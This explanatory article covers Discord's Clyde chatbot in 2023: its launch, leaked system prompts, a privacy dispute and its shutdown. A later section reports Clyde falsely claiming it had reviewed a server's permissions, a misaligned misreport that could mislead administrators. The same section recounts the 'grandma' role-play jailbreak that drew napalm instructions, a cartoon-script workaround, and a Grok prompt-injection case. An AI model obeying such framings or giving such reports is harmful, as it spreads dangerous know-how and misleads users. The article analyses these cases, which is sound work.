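# Discord's Clyde chatbot: its launch, misuse and shutdown in 2023

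## What Clyde was and how Discord launched it

Clyde was a chatbot that the American chat platform Discord tested from March 2023 and switched off by 1 December that year. It used technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to answer people in their ordinary Discord conversations. Outside Discord, it is known mainly for one incident, in which a user got it to give instructions for making napalm by having it play a dead grandmother.

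Discord opened in 2015 and drew mainly video game players at first, though groups with other interests soon joined. People use it to talk by text, voice and video, either privately or in servers, which are community spaces with their own channels, members, owner and moderators. A server can have anywhere from a few members to several million. Discord said in March 2023 that it had 150 million users and 19 million servers, according to ETCentric's *Discord Integrates OpenAI Tech, Updates AI-Driven Features* (2023).

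Many servers also have bots, automatic accounts that post messages or carry out commands. Outside developers write most of them, and a server's owner chooses which to invite. Discord already had its own helper named Clyde before it launched the chatbot. This older Clyde answered slash commands (typed instructions such as "/kick", which removes a member) and sent people private notices when something went wrong. It could not hold a conversation. The fan-written Discord Wiki calls it a "fake bot" and lists some of its notices, including one sent to people who tried to message someone who had blocked them. Because Discord reused the name, only the details of a user's 2023 complaint about "Clyde" show whether it concerns the older helper or the chatbot.

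### How a chatbot of this kind produces an answer

Discord did not build the language model behind Clyde. Ars Technica's *Discord hops the generative AI train with ChatGPT-style tools* (2023) noted that OpenAI had announced a new interface to its model for other companies earlier in March 2023. A company's software uses such an interface to send text to the model and receive text back.

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and refuse some requests. When a company puts such a model into its own product, the company's software typically places a system prompt before the user's message. Rickard (2023), in *A List of Leaked System Prompts*, describes system prompts as the initial instructions that set the boundaries of the conversation, such as rules to follow, topics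 to avoid and how to format a reply. The software usually adds some earlier messages too, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The model receives all of this as a single text. It generates a continuation a fragment at a time, and the software posts the result as the chatbot's reply.

The model produces refusals by the same process. When someone asks for the recipe for an explosive, the model's further training makes a polite "no" the most probable continuation. That probability depends on the wording of the whole text, so rewording the request can change the result. Users call wording that gets past a refusal a jailbreak. A company can add separate filters that check messages before or after the model handles them. Discord told Clyde's users that it had "safeguards in place" but did not tell them what these were.

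### The announcement of 9 March 2023

Discord (2023) announced the new Clyde on 9 March and promised to release it the following week as a free public experiment in a limited number of servers. Typing "@Clyde" in any channel there would call the chatbot, which would otherwise stay silent. It could answer questions, hold an extended conversation with several people at once, recommend playlists, post GIFs and emojis, and open a thread (a side conversation within a channel) for a group of friends. Engadget's *With the help of OpenAI, Discord is finally adding conversation summaries* reported that people saw an opt-in prompt the first time they used Clyde, and that administrators could turn it off for their whole server. Discord also made promises about what OpenAI could do with users' data, which were soon disputed.

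Journalists first saw Clyde demonstrated at an online press event. PC Gamer's *Discord is injecting AI into every server, starting with ChatGPT* describes a user asking for the time and weather in Tokyo, and then for a superhero film GIF that captured the joy of watching movies with friends. Clyde replied within seconds with a GIF from the television crime drama *Rizzoli & Isles*, captioned "WATCHING MOVIES". The reporter wrote that he might have found this cute a year earlier, but that the novelty of AI chatbots had worn off and that Clyde appeared no different from ChatGPT.

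Alongside Clyde, Discord announced two other features that also used OpenAI's technology. AutoMod AI extended a moderation tool that Discord had introduced in June 2022 and that had since blocked more than 45 million messages. The original AutoMod matched messages against lists of words. The new version was meant to apply a server's written rules in context, so that it would flag a call for "death to all hamsters" but allow a list of the leading causes of hamster death. In the demonstration, a human moderator still had to confirm each flag. The other feature, Conversation Summaries, grouped a busy channel's messages by topic and gave each topic a title and a short summary for people who had been away.

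Discord presented all this as a response to what its users were already doing. It reported that more than 30 million people used AI apps on Discord every month and that almost 3 million servers included some kind of AI experience. That was about one user in five and one server in six. The largest server, with more than 13 million members, belonged to Midjourney, an image generator that people operated by typing in Discord channels. Users had made over a billion images with AI apps, and more than a tenth of new users were joining specifically for communities built around AI. These figures are Discord's own, and they describe tools that people had sought out or invited in, so they are weak evidence of how many wanted a chatbot from Discord itself.

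Discord nevertheless said in its announcement that it would test and improve Clyde until it "becomes a fundamental part of the Discord experience soon". PC Gamer understood that the company planned to bring Clyde to every server eventually.

### The warning before release

Anjney Midha, who ran Discord's platform ecosystem, discussed the risks with The Verge several days before anyone outside the company could use the chatbot. In *Discord starts testing ChatGPT-powered Clyde chatbot and other AI features* (2023), he said he was "very familiar with people trying to jailbreak" language models and with attempts to make them produce unsavory statements or break terms of service. He thought the only real protection was to "build with your real users". Discord was therefore starting slowly with a group of alpha users (people who try unfinished features) and would use their feedback to "tweak and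 tune the models". The company would not tell The Verge how many users or servers the test included.

The Verge itself predicted outright that many people would ignore Discord's warnings and try to jailbreak Clyde, and it pointed to the platform's young and technically skilled users as a particular difficulty. Midha's remarks imply much the same expectation, which he gave as the reason for the pace of the release. Digital Trends' *Discord is taking ChatGPT out of your browser and into your server* interpreted the interview the same way and listed likely jailbreaks among the main reasons for the slow rollout.

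In a notice shown before their first conversation, Discord told users not to share secrets with Clyde or rely on it for advice, support or safety issues, and warned that its answers might be "biased, misleading, harmful, or inaccurate". Discord had foreseen the general kind of trouble that came later, and its main precaution was to keep the audience small while it learned.

### The system prompt that users posted

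Discord did not publish Clyde's system prompt. Several users posted what they believed was its text, but the company confirmed none of these versions. *Discord Clyde AI Prompt Leak 2023*, posted by the user ayebrian (2023) on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains a version time-stamped 25 June 2023. This version begins by naming the model Clyde and placing it in a Discord server. It then lists the people in the conversation, with a space for each user's name, pronouns and "bio", a short profile description written by the user. It allows the model to use these details to answer questions or to "add flavor" to its replies. It ends with the current time, which a language model cannot supply on its own.

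Such texts need some caution because people generally obtain them by coaxing the chatbot into repeating its instructions, and its output can mix real instructions with invented ones. Below the first text, ayebrian added a second version, which mentions web searches, with the remark "I'm not sure in this one." An earlier text, which dhd5076 (2023) posted with a time stamp of 20 April, ends with a paragraph about having fun and making new friends on Discord, which sounds more like a welcome message than an instruction to a model. A comment beneath it gives another text, from 19 July, in which the supposed prompt runs straight into first-person answers to a user's questions.

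Even so, the core of these texts is probably genuine. The April, June and July texts open in nearly the same words, and all invite the model to use information about the people in the chat. The software directory There's An AI For That lists user profiles and server information among the things Clyde accessed, and its entry appears to paraphrase Discord's help page.

Clyde's behavior also fits the texts. The April version includes instructions for mentioning people and sending GIFs. In a post on Discord's support forum, *Clyde pings users at random*, an early tester said the chatbot did both too much. It immediately notified five people who had not spoken to it, and most of the GIF links it sent were dead. The July version includes instructions to use a "friendly, warm, and farcical" style and to reply casually in only a few words. In *Clyde AI seems to be growing worse*, TimeShade complained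 of such a change, with answers like "no u" and "I don't feel like it". The post is undated, so it may describe another revision, but it suggests that Discord adjusted Clyde's manner during the test.

None of the posted versions of the prompt lists forbidden subjects. The closest they come is a line in the April text about keeping messages appropriate and respectful. If the texts are more or less complete, Discord relied on OpenAI's training of the model, and any filters outside the prompt, to make Clyde refuse dangerous requests.

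### Which model it was

Press reports in 2023 often called Clyde a version of ChatGPT. Discord referred more vaguely to "OpenAI technology", while The Verge wrote that Clyde was "currently based on the same technology that powers ChatGPT". Neither gave a version number. Users later attached the label GPT-3.5 to Clyde. In *Clyde AI 2023 claims access to server settings*, for example, a paying ChatGPT subscriber attributed Clyde's false statements to "typical GPTv3.5 hallucinations", meaning falsehoods that a model presents as fact.

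That is a reasonable guess based on the chatbot's behavior. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT on the day of Discord's announcement, and OpenAI did not release its successor, GPT-4, until 14 March. But Discord could have changed models at any point in the following months, and users could not have known for certain.

### From test servers to direct messages

Discord's help page, as quoted by the technology site PiunikaWeb, described a beta for a small percentage of servers, whose administrators would see a banner a few days before Clyde became available. Some administrators thought the banner meant Clyde was already available. *Clyde AI isn't activating*, a forum post probably from April, describes a user who learned that the server was a test server for Clyde and found the feature switched on in the settings, but got no response.

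How Discord chose the servers is uncertain. A user replying to Flaffy in *How to add "Clyde" bot to AI server?* said that a server had to have fewer than 200 members, lack Discord's "community" status, and fall within the rollout range, which then gave a new server about a 10 percent chance. The exchange seems to date from June. Discord did not confirm these conditions, but a preference for small private groups would fit Midha's account of a cautious start.

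Clyde was available in private conversations by about July. At launch, The Verge had written that users could message Clyde directly, and Engadget had mentioned private chats among friends. But Discord's announcement described Clyde only in servers, and users treated direct messages as something new when they arrived. In the forum post *Clyde's terrible memory*, Eaglewing747 wrote that Clyde "recently became available on my DMs". Eaglewing747 was glad to have somewhere to ask embarrassing questions, but found that Clyde lost track whenever the subject changed. In another post, *Ability to disable Clyde chat AI in Group DMs*, a user objected that members of a private group chat could not turn Clyde off, although a server's administrators could. Neither post is dated, so the month is an estimate from their place in the forum's numbering.

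Gizmodo's *It's Time to Say Goodbye to Clyde, Discord's AI Chatbot* (2023) reported that Discord announced the end of the test in November, telling users they would lose the ability to call Clyde in "DMs, Group DMs or server chats". Discord also told Gizmodo that Clyde had been an experiment in "a small percentage of servers". Discord had 19 million servers, so even one percent would have been 190,000.

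## The dispute over privacy and consent

Discord was already revising its privacy policy when it announced Clyde on 9 March 2023. The new version, dated 24 February, was due to take effect on 27 March. After the announcement, users noticed that it no longer contained Discord's promise not to store their calls. Many concluded that the company would record their conversations and feed them to an AI.

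### What Discord removed and then restored

In the policy then in force, dated March 2022, Discord (2022) stated that it generally did not store calls or shared screens, and that it would tell users in advance if its practice on calls changed. Discord removed both statements from the revision. According to Slashdot's *Discord Promises Outraged Users It Won't Store Call Recordings*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report, the revision kept a list of the content Discord collected. The list now included voice messages and "short recordings of GoLive activity" (Go Live is Discord's tool for streaming a game or a screen to other people).

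| Subject | Policy in force from March 2022 | Revision before the complaints | Revision as it took effect on 27 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | "We generally do not store the contents of video or voice calls or channels" | No such sentence | Same sentence as in 2022 |
| Advance notice | If that changed, "we would disclose that to you in advance" | No such sentence | Same sentence as in 2022 |
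| Shared screens | "We also don't store streaming content", apart from a thumbnail kept for a short time | No such sentence | Same sentence as in 2022 |
| Voice messages and short recordings of streams | Not on the list of collected content | On the list | On the list, with a new sentence about possible features for short recordings |

The shortened version omitted Discord's promise not to record calls, but it did not say that Discord would record them. In the final version, Discord (2023) restored every missing sentence word for word and added that it might build features to help users "create or send short recordings". Ars Technica took this to mean that Discord might collect some such content in future. However, the added sentence concerns recordings that users make, which is much narrower than a right to record everyone's calls.

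Complaints appeared within a day of the AI announcement. Tubefilter's *Discord's new AI features aren't getting a warm welcome* (2023), published on 10 March, described the replies to Discord's tweet as almost all negative and noted that several people pointed to the missing sentences. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, collected other examples. One Twitter user warned friends in art servers not to post anything they did not want "fed into the meat grinder", including work covered by confidentiality agreements. On Discord's own forum, one user wrote in *Privacy Policy Changes and AI bot opt-in options* that they no longer felt safe sharing art or joining public voice calls, and wanted the old sentences back. Dot Esports' *Discord users are worried their conversations and content are being used* reported as fact that Discord would train the new tools on users' text, voice and video chats.

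Discord amended the AI announcement on 9 March itself to say that Clyde did not record, store or use call data, an addition Tubefilter had quoted by the next day. On 10 March it also edited its notice of the policy changes, *Important Policy Updates* (2023), to state that Discord did not store or record voice or video content. But the policy still lacked the old sentences when TechRadar (2023) published a long criticism on 11 March. Gizmodo checked copies saved by the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and found that the sentences were back a day later. On 13 March Discord confirmed the restoration and added further clarifications to both the notice and the announcement.

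Press accounts got two details wrong. Gizmodo wrote that Discord added the assurance about Clyde and call data after TechRadar's criticism, but Tubefilter had quoted it the day before TechRadar's article appeared. GameSpot's *Discord Reverses Privacy Policy Changes After AI Backlash* stated that the policy changes "were only live for one day". GameSpot was relying on Gizmodo, whose "one day" was the time between TechRadar's article and the restoration. If the sentences were missing from 24 February, the shortened version had been on Discord's website for about 16 days. That version never took effect, because the 2022 policy applied until 26 March and Discord restored the wording two weeks before then. The final version is still dated 24 February, so someone who reads only that version cannot tell that it was corrected.

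### The argument over what Discord's assurances were worth

TechRadar dismissed the assurance about Clyde in Discord's blog post, arguing that a blog post has no legal weight where it contradicts a privacy policy. The assurance was also circular, because the sentence before it allowed Clyde to store and use information "as described in our Privacy Policy", and the revised policy no longer protected calls. TechRadar reasoned that Discord would have put the same promise in the policy if it had meant it.

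Discord told users in its notice of the changes that the revised policies "are what actually govern your use of Discord", which supports TechRadar's view of which text mattered. But omitting a promise from the policy does not contradict a promise made elsewhere, and Discord could have chosen not to record calls under either version. TechRadar also asserted that Discord was now collecting video, voice and streams. It imagined authorities obtaining conversations about medical procedures that had become illegal, and film companies tracing people who streamed pirated films. Nothing in the revised policy established that Discord was collecting this material. TechRadar acknowledged that its concerns might be a false alarm.

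Discord replied that its practice had not changed. Before it restored the wording, a representative told PC Gamer (*Discord says it's still not recording your voice chats or livestreams*) that the company had only clarified outdated language because of upcoming features, and that Discord "does not store or record user content without their knowledge". This promise was weaker than the one Discord had deleted, because a company could record every call and still keep it by displaying a notice. Discord's statement of 13 March was closer to the old wording. It said that as a "standard practice" Discord did not store or record the contents of voice and video channels, and that its edits had "inadvertently caused confusion".

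It was less clear to reporters why Discord had made the edits. Gizmodo asked and received no details, and GameSpot repeated that the company had given no explanation. Discord told Snopes that it had made the changes to support features such as voice messages and short recordings of streams. According to Tubefilter, someone who claimed to work for Discord had already written much the same on Reddit by 10 March. This explanation accounts well for what Discord added to the policy but not for what it removed, because the final version contains both the new features and the old promises.

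Snopes found no evidence that Discord would feed an AI any content that users uploaded. It based this on the two policies, the AI announcement and the spokesperson's answers, so its finding shows that the rumor had no documentary support. Snopes could not examine what Discord's systems did with the data.

The finding should also be read narrowly, because Discord did use some content to build its own automated systems. Its 2022 policy allowed it to use reported content and public posts to develop models that detect forbidden material. The 2023 version added usernames, avatars, profiles and server names to the examples. Another passage covered content that Discord could use to run features and find harmful material. In that passage, the new version replaced "public spaces" with "larger spaces", without stating a size. These changes were more relevant to the use of people's posts than the missing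 sentences about calls, but they attracted much less attention.

### Calls, messages and training

The alarm combined three separate questions: whether Discord recorded calls, which messages Clyde could read, and whether OpenAI could train its models on Discord users' messages.

The evidence favors Discord on whether it recorded calls. None of the reports included a recording or described a system for making one, and Gizmodo noted that Discord had announced no AI feature that used voice, video or shared screens. Some users shared instructions for switching off what they took to be a recording feature, and Dot Esports recommended following them. TechRadar also advised turning off the data settings in Discord's privacy menu, but these did not control call recording. According to the 2022 policy, they limited "event and log information", which Discord used to study how people used the service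 and to personalize it.

Clyde could read users' messages, though its access was limited at first. Discord (2023) promised that Clyde could read only messages "sent directly to it or sent in a thread it created". Garg's *How to Use AI in Discord* explains how this worked. Clyde could see messages that mentioned it and replies to its own messages, but no others in the channel. Before answering a second time, it opened a thread if the user had permission to create one. It could then read every message anyone wrote in that thread, and it answered those it classified as meant for it.

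Clyde's access seems to have widened when it reached private group chats around July. *Ability to disable Clyde chat AI in Group DMs*, a user's post citing Discord's help article, said that Clyde read all recent messages in a group chat and could see profile information, and that OpenAI stored the information. If this user's paraphrase is accurate, Discord's March promise no longer described the product, although Discord left it in the announcement, and one person could expose a whole group's conversation by calling Clyde. Someone replied to the post, "Don't chat to clyde then!", but that would not have protected a member whose friends used it. The user had also asked Clyde what it did with people's data and got answers of "varying incorrectness".

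Discord's promise about message access did not cover the other two AI features of March 2023. Gizmodo pointed this out and doubted that either feature could work without analyzing what people wrote. AutoMod AI had to read messages to check them against a server's rules, and Conversation Summaries had to read a channel to summarize it. Both were optional, but a server's administrators decided whether to use them, not the members whose messages were processed. For people concerned about the privacy of their written messages, these two features raised a larger issue than the first version of Clyde.

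Discord did extend the promise on training to all three features, repeating under each one in the amended announcement that OpenAI "cannot use Discord user data to train its general models". Discord did not explain "general", so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have trained a specialized model for Discord. A ban on training also does not stop a company from receiving or keeping data. Clyde had to send text to OpenAI's model to answer anyone, and the 2023 policy allowed Discord to provide information to vendors that did specific work for it. OpenAI therefore received what people wrote to Clyde, but there was no support for the claim that Discord would hand over every upload as training material.

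### Clyde in servers that had not asked for it

In a later, undated forum post, *Regarding the current reveal of Discord pushing their AI Bot onto servers*, a user objected that Discord was adding Clyde to servers without the owners' consent and threatened to sue if the bot learned from the user's messages. The user had heard about the additions from others and described no case of their own. In an update, the user wrote that "apparently" nobody could ban Clyde and that Discord switched it on automatically. Several people agreed in the replies, including a server owner who claimed they could not disable it. Discord did not answer in the thread.

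Other accounts confirm part of this. *Clyde AI isn't activating* describes a server where Clyde was already on in the settings. In July, Maurya (2023) wrote in *How To Add & Use Clyde AI On Discord (Guide)* that Clyde was "automatically installed" and that administrators received a notification. A commenter on *Clyde pings users at random* asked Discord to make Clyde "opt in, not opt out", which is consistent with Clyde being on by default. Garg, however, wrote that administrators had to enable Clyde first. Discord may have changed the procedure during the test, or Garg may have expected Clyde to work like the other two features.

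Discord did not act in secret, however. It promised administrators a banner in advance, and its help page, quoted by PiunikaWeb, directed them to the "Integrations" page of their server settings. PC Gamer had reported in March that they could turn Clyde off in those settings. The owner who could not disable Clyde may have missed the setting or encountered a fault. Alternatively, the ordinary ban command may have failed on Clyde while the setting worked, which would explain how the claim that the bot could not be removed began.

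The complaint is therefore right that Discord turned Clyde on in at least some servers whose owners had not requested it, but probably wrong that the owners could not remove it. Discord had described its approach to Clyde as "optional-only". This was accurate in that people could decline to use Clyde, but server owners were used to bots that joined only when invited.

### Discord's privacy changes since

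The short recordings that Discord had mentioned to Snopes became a feature called Clips. PC Gamer's *Discord's new Clips feature elicits privacy fears* explains that people who stream in a voice channel can save up to two minutes at a time, including other members' voices. Discord notifies everyone in the channel when someone with Clips enabled starts streaming, and members can exclude their own voices. Social media users again claimed that Discord was recording people without their knowledge. PC Gamer responded that ordinary screen-capture software gives no notice and no way to opt out.

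Android Authority's *Discord just made your calls more private, but users still aren't happy* reported that Discord has encrypted voice and video calls end to end by default since March 2026. Only the participants' devices can decode these calls, so Discord cannot listen in from its servers. The exception is stage channels, where a few speakers address an audience. A later edition of Discord's *Important Policy Updates* dropped the old "generally" and stated that the company "does not record your voice and video calls".

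Discord's *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover* (2026), published on 27 October, announced that every server listed in the company's public directory would have a page on the open web from 16 November. These pages may include automated summaries of discussions in public channels. The messages themselves are due to appear on the pages and in web search from mid-December. Parrish (2026), in *Some Discord Server Messages Are About To Show Up In Web Search*, also reported a December start. Discord counts more than 63,000 such servers, each with at least 1,000 members. The change does not cover private servers or direct messages.

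Public channels are included unless an administrator opts them out. Members can withhold their own messages with a single setting, but this does not affect the summaries, which only administrators can turn off. Discord will not show usernames or avatars beside the messages it publishes.

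## The grandma exploit and Clyde's other failures

In April 2023, about a month after Discord began testing Clyde, a user got the chatbot to explain how to make napalm, a sticky fuel used in flamethrowers and firebombs. Gizmodo Australia found the conversation on Mastodon, a network of independently run social media sites, where an administrator called Annie had shared it. Gizmodo identified the person talking to Clyde only as "a user", so it is unclear whether this was Annie.

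### The grandmother and the cartoon script

The user asked Clyde to play a dead grandmother who used to talk at bedtime about making napalm. Clyde answered in character, calling the user "dearie" and describing the grandmother's work as important but hazardous. It then named specific ingredients, which Gizmodo Australia left out of its article. Clyde ended by saying it hoped the user would never see napalm in action and telling them to get some rest. Nobody reported checking whether the instructions were correct, and a language model can make up a recipe.

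By 19 April users were calling this the "grandma exploit", and some were trying to outdo it. One asked Clyde for an episode of the adult cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which the two main characters make napalm. Clyde refused, saying it could not create content involving "violence, harm, or illegal activities". A user called GiornoPizza got around the refusal by giving the episode a cautionary message, which according to Gizmodo Australia "seemed to do the trick". The article does not describe how much the script revealed.

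The cartoon case is better evidence about Clyde's safeguards than the more famous grandma exploit. In the cartoon case, Clyde recognized the subject and refused, then apparently complied when the user changed the story around it. In the grandma case, nobody showed how Clyde would have answered a direct question about napalm.

Neither user needed technical skill, and jailbreaking chatbots was already a hobby before the grandma exploit. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, published on 8 April, Metz (2023) described people who got past ChatGPT's restrictions for fun. One of her examples was a request for help picking a lock, which ChatGPT refused when asked directly. Before Clyde's release, Discord's Anjney Midha had expected such attempts.

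*Jailbroken* (2023), a study of how safety training fails, offers two explanations that fit these cases. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a request to play a part can push the model to follow instructions at the expense of avoiding harm. Developers also train refusals on much less varied text than they use to teach the model language, so a model that refuses a direct question may still answer it inside a bedtime story. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this second weakness as overfitting, meaning that the refusals fit the training examples too closely.

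Discord does not seem to have added rules to Clyde's system prompt in response. The versions users posted over the next three months still listed no forbidden subjects.

Jailbreaks still work in 2026. Researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), although that result does not show how often role-play in particular still works.

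### Which chatbot gave which instructions

According to later accounts, Clyde gave instructions for making napalm, methamphetamine and malware. The evidence is good for napalm and weaker for methamphetamine, but it suggests Clyde was not involved in the malware instructions.

Much of the confusion began with Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI*, which has almost the same text as Gizmodo Australia's page, so the two count as a single account. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, wrote about the case on 20 April and relied on a report by the technology site TechCrunch. A third account comes from an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'*, includes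 a summary that the monitor labels as AI-generated.

| Instructions | Gizmodo Australia and Kotaku | Raicu, citing TechCrunch | OECD summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napalm | Clyde in both conversations, but ChatGPT in a closing remark | Clyde | Clyde |
| Linux malware | ChatGPT | Not mentioned | Clyde |
| Methamphetamine | Not mentioned | Clyde | Clyde |

The napalm answers came from Clyde, which the article names in both conversations. The closing remark that ChatGPT would give out the recipe is probably loose wording, since the article also calls Clyde "ChatGPT-enhanced". Kotaku made the mistake more prominent with a subheading that credits ChatGPT with both napalm and malware and doesn't mention Discord's chatbot.

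The malware came from ChatGPT, and nothing in the article connects it with Clyde. In that variant, the user asked for a film script in which a grandmother recites the code of Linux malware to her grandson. Liam Galvin wrote on Twitter on 19 April that he could not get this to work with ChatGPT at first, but succeeded after making the request more indirect. Gizmodo Australia did not report testing whether the code would run.

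The OECD summary nevertheless attributes the malware to Clyde. A second passage in the entry, which explains why the monitor counted the case, is inconsistent with the summary. It mentions "AI chatbots" in the plural and leaves out methamphetamine. Most likely, the software condensed an article about two chatbots into a summary that was only about Clyde.

The evidence that Clyde gave instructions for making methamphetamine is secondhand. In *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*, Raicu cited a TechCrunch report that users had been able to "trick" Clyde into giving instructions for "things like napalm and meth". She did not describe the conversation or the wording that produced the instructions. The claim is credible as a press report from the week of the events, but her account gives no reason to think that the user obtained the methamphetamine instructions through the grandma exploit. The OECD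 summary, however, attributes all three sets of instructions to that exploit.

### Why this was not prompt injection

The OECD summary also calls the case an example of "prompt injection attacks". In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. The user does not write the instructions, usually does not see them, and is often the victim.

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, placed encrypted instructions on a web page with the key to decode them. When a user asked the chatbot Grok to summarize the page, Grok decoded and followed the instructions, which were to build a supposed decryption key from the user's personal data and send it to an address the attacker controlled.

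The napalm case was a jailbreak, because the user wrote the misleading request, sent it directly to Clyde and got the answer they wanted. Some security writers use "prompt injection" for any text that overrides a model's instructions, and the OECD label would be defensible under that definition. But the label would then cover two problems that need different remedies. A developer can reduce jailbreaks by making the model refuse more reliably, whereas protection against prompt injection depends on keeping the model from treating a web page or a stranger's message as a command.

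Clyde may also have been open to prompt injection. If the prompts that users posted are genuine, its software gave the model the profile descriptions of people in the conversation, so a member could have written instructions in their profile for Clyde to follow when someone else called it. No account of the April case describes anyone doing this.

### How much harm the answers did

The press accounts and the OECD entry don't mention any injuries or anyone who tried to make napalm with Clyde's help. Two public records of AI failures give different impressions of how serious the case was.

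The OECD monitor classifies a case as an incident if an AI system has contributed to harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could. It counted the Clyde case as an incident. Its explanation says people could be hurt "if the information is used maliciously", but then treats the spread of dangerous knowledge as a harm that had already happened. The entry also lists physical injury among the types of harm, although it describes no injured person. "Hazard" would fit the known facts better. An AI system wrote this explanation too, and the monitor warns readers not to present its contents as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

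On 5 December 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Discord* page listed three incidents, none involving Clyde. In one, Discord's automated image moderation reportedly led to more than 8,000 accounts being wrongly banned over harmless pictures such as chessboards and spreadsheets. The others concerned malware that reached a Disney employee's computer and a man in Delhi who allegedly circulated obscene AI-made images of an acquaintance on Discord servers. All three involved loss or abuse. But Clyde's absence may mean only that nobody filed the case under Discord's name, since the page collects only cases that the database connects with Discord, and people submit reports to the database.

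The napalm answer was arguably not dangerous, since people could find such information without a chatbot. PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* describes a similar case, in which a jailbreak got ChatGPT to explain briefly how one might begin to make illicit substances, a subject it would not discuss when asked directly. The writer accepted that a Google search would have given far more detail, but still thought the result mattered because it exposed flaws in the chatbots' safeguards.

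Clyde's napalm instructions probably added little immediate danger, since the general composition of napalm has been public for decades and a determined person did not need Discord to find it. That is a weaker defense of the product, because Discord had told users that Clyde had safeguards. Clyde's first answer to the cartoon request shows that one of them covered this subject, but changing the story was enough to get around it. The same weakness would matter much more for information that people cannot easily look up.

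### Failures in ordinary use

Most people who complained about Clyde on Discord's forum had not tried to jailbreak it. Their reports attracted less attention than the napalm recipe, but some are better documented.

In the most detailed account, *Clyde AI 2023 claims access to server settings*, a user quoted several exchanges in which they had asked Clyde to review who could read and write in which channels. Clyde agreed to check and asked for a moment, but more than an hour later it was still promising an answer. On another occasion it reported that it had found no conflicts in the permissions and that everything looked good. When the user later opened a new conversation, Clyde said it had no access to server settings.

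The two claims contradict each other and both appear in the user's text, so this is stronger evidence than a general complaint about accuracy. An administrator who believed Clyde had checked the permissions might have left a private channel open to the wrong people. The user suggested changing the system prompt so Clyde would tell people at the start that it was only there for general conversation.

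*Clyde pings users at random*, a firsthand account with counts but no transcript, describes Clyde pinging five uninvolved people, which means it sent them notifications by typing their names after an @ sign. When the tester told it to stop, it pinged another person to apologize. A commenter later reported that Clyde would notify everyone in the server if asked, and that it opened threads and attributed them to other people. Administrators could block the mass notifications through the server's permissions, but the commenter worried about Clyde arriving in larger servers with these abilities switched on.

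A commenter in the same thread tested one of the features Discord had advertised by asking Clyde six times for a GIF of a puppy. Four of its links led to pages that did not exist, and the other two led to unrelated GIFs. The commenter concluded that Clyde was making up addresses on Tenor, a public GIF library, and could not check what a link contained. That fits how language models work, since they can write an address in the right format without checking that the page exists. It might also explain the mismatched GIF at the press demonstration. The commenter also pointed out that a wrong link could lead to something offensive, because anyone can upload to Tenor.

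There is less evidence that Clyde invented other material. Stealth Optional's *Discord AI Clyde is going offline in December* (2023) recalled that Clyde had told the site's staff about nonexistent films and quoted things that members of their server had never said. The writer gave no examples, though both errors are common in language models. The article also mentioned the napalm requests but did not say they caused Clyde's closure.

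Clyde's rudeness is harder to classify as a failure, because Discord may have asked for it. TimeShade, who complained about answers like "no u", also reported that when people relied on Clyde, it told them to go and do something stupid. A commenter blamed training on Discord users' messages, but a simpler explanation is the farcical style requested in the apparent July system prompt. TimeShade's larger complaint was that Clyde had become less accurate as it became more talkative, but the post doesn't compare earlier and later answers.

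Claims that Clyde posted slurs have the weakest support. Gizmodo Australia, Kotaku, Raicu and Stealth Optional all listed Clyde's failures or things users had made it do, but none mentioned slurs. A jailbreak could plausibly have produced one, but the claim remains a rumor without a dated conversation to support it.

### Discord's warning and the word "experimental"

Discord's notice to new users had warned about much of this, and the company called Clyde experimental. Users who believed Clyde's report on their server's permissions had ignored the advice not to rely on it.

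Raicu objected to what she saw as the growing use of "experimental" as "some kind of talisman". She connected Discord's warning with a Bloomberg article about Google, in which employees said their leaders hoped the public would forgive the faults of products labeled as experiments. She doubted that the label should spare a company from accountability for a product it had released to the public, particularly one that other services quickly adopted. As an analogy, she imagined scientists releasing revived woolly mammoths into city neighborhoods and porcelain shops because laboratory tests could not show how the animals would behave in the real world.

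The comparison is unfair to Discord in one respect, because the test had some of the controls that the word "experiment" implies. Discord limited Clyde to a small share of servers, and administrators could turn it off. But Discord had also described Clyde the way a company describes a product launch, saying it hoped to make Clyde fundamental to the platform soon.

Discord also showed the warning only to people who started a conversation with Clyde, a limitation Raicu did not discuss. Everyone in a channel could read the replies, and Clyde could ping people who had never called it. A warning might stop a user from trusting a bad answer, but it could do little in the napalm case, because the person who asked for the recipe wanted it and any danger would have been to others.

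Raicu expected the courts to settle whether such labels protect companies, and the first rulings have differed. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users that the chatbot could be wrong. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

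## The shutdown and the reasons given for it

Discord announced the end of Clyde in a short note on the chatbot's support page. Users noticed the note on 16 November 2023, as Horetski reported in *Discord’s OpenAI powered chatbot Clyde is officially shutting down* (2023). Discord said it would deactivate Clyde at the end of the month, and that by 1 December people would no longer be able to call it in private messages, group chats or servers. The company thanked users for their "support & feedback" but gave no reason for the shutdown.

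A day later The Verge added a statement from Kellyn Slone, Discord's director of product communications, to its report, *Discord is shutting down its AI chatbot Clyde*. Slone called Clyde "an experiment shared with a small percentage of servers" and "one iteration" of the company's work on new features, and said Discord looked forward to "unveiling new user experiences in the future". Warren wrote in the same report that Discord "isn't saying exactly why it's shutting down". Gizmodo received the same sentences from Discord, so the company had evidently prepared them for the press in general.

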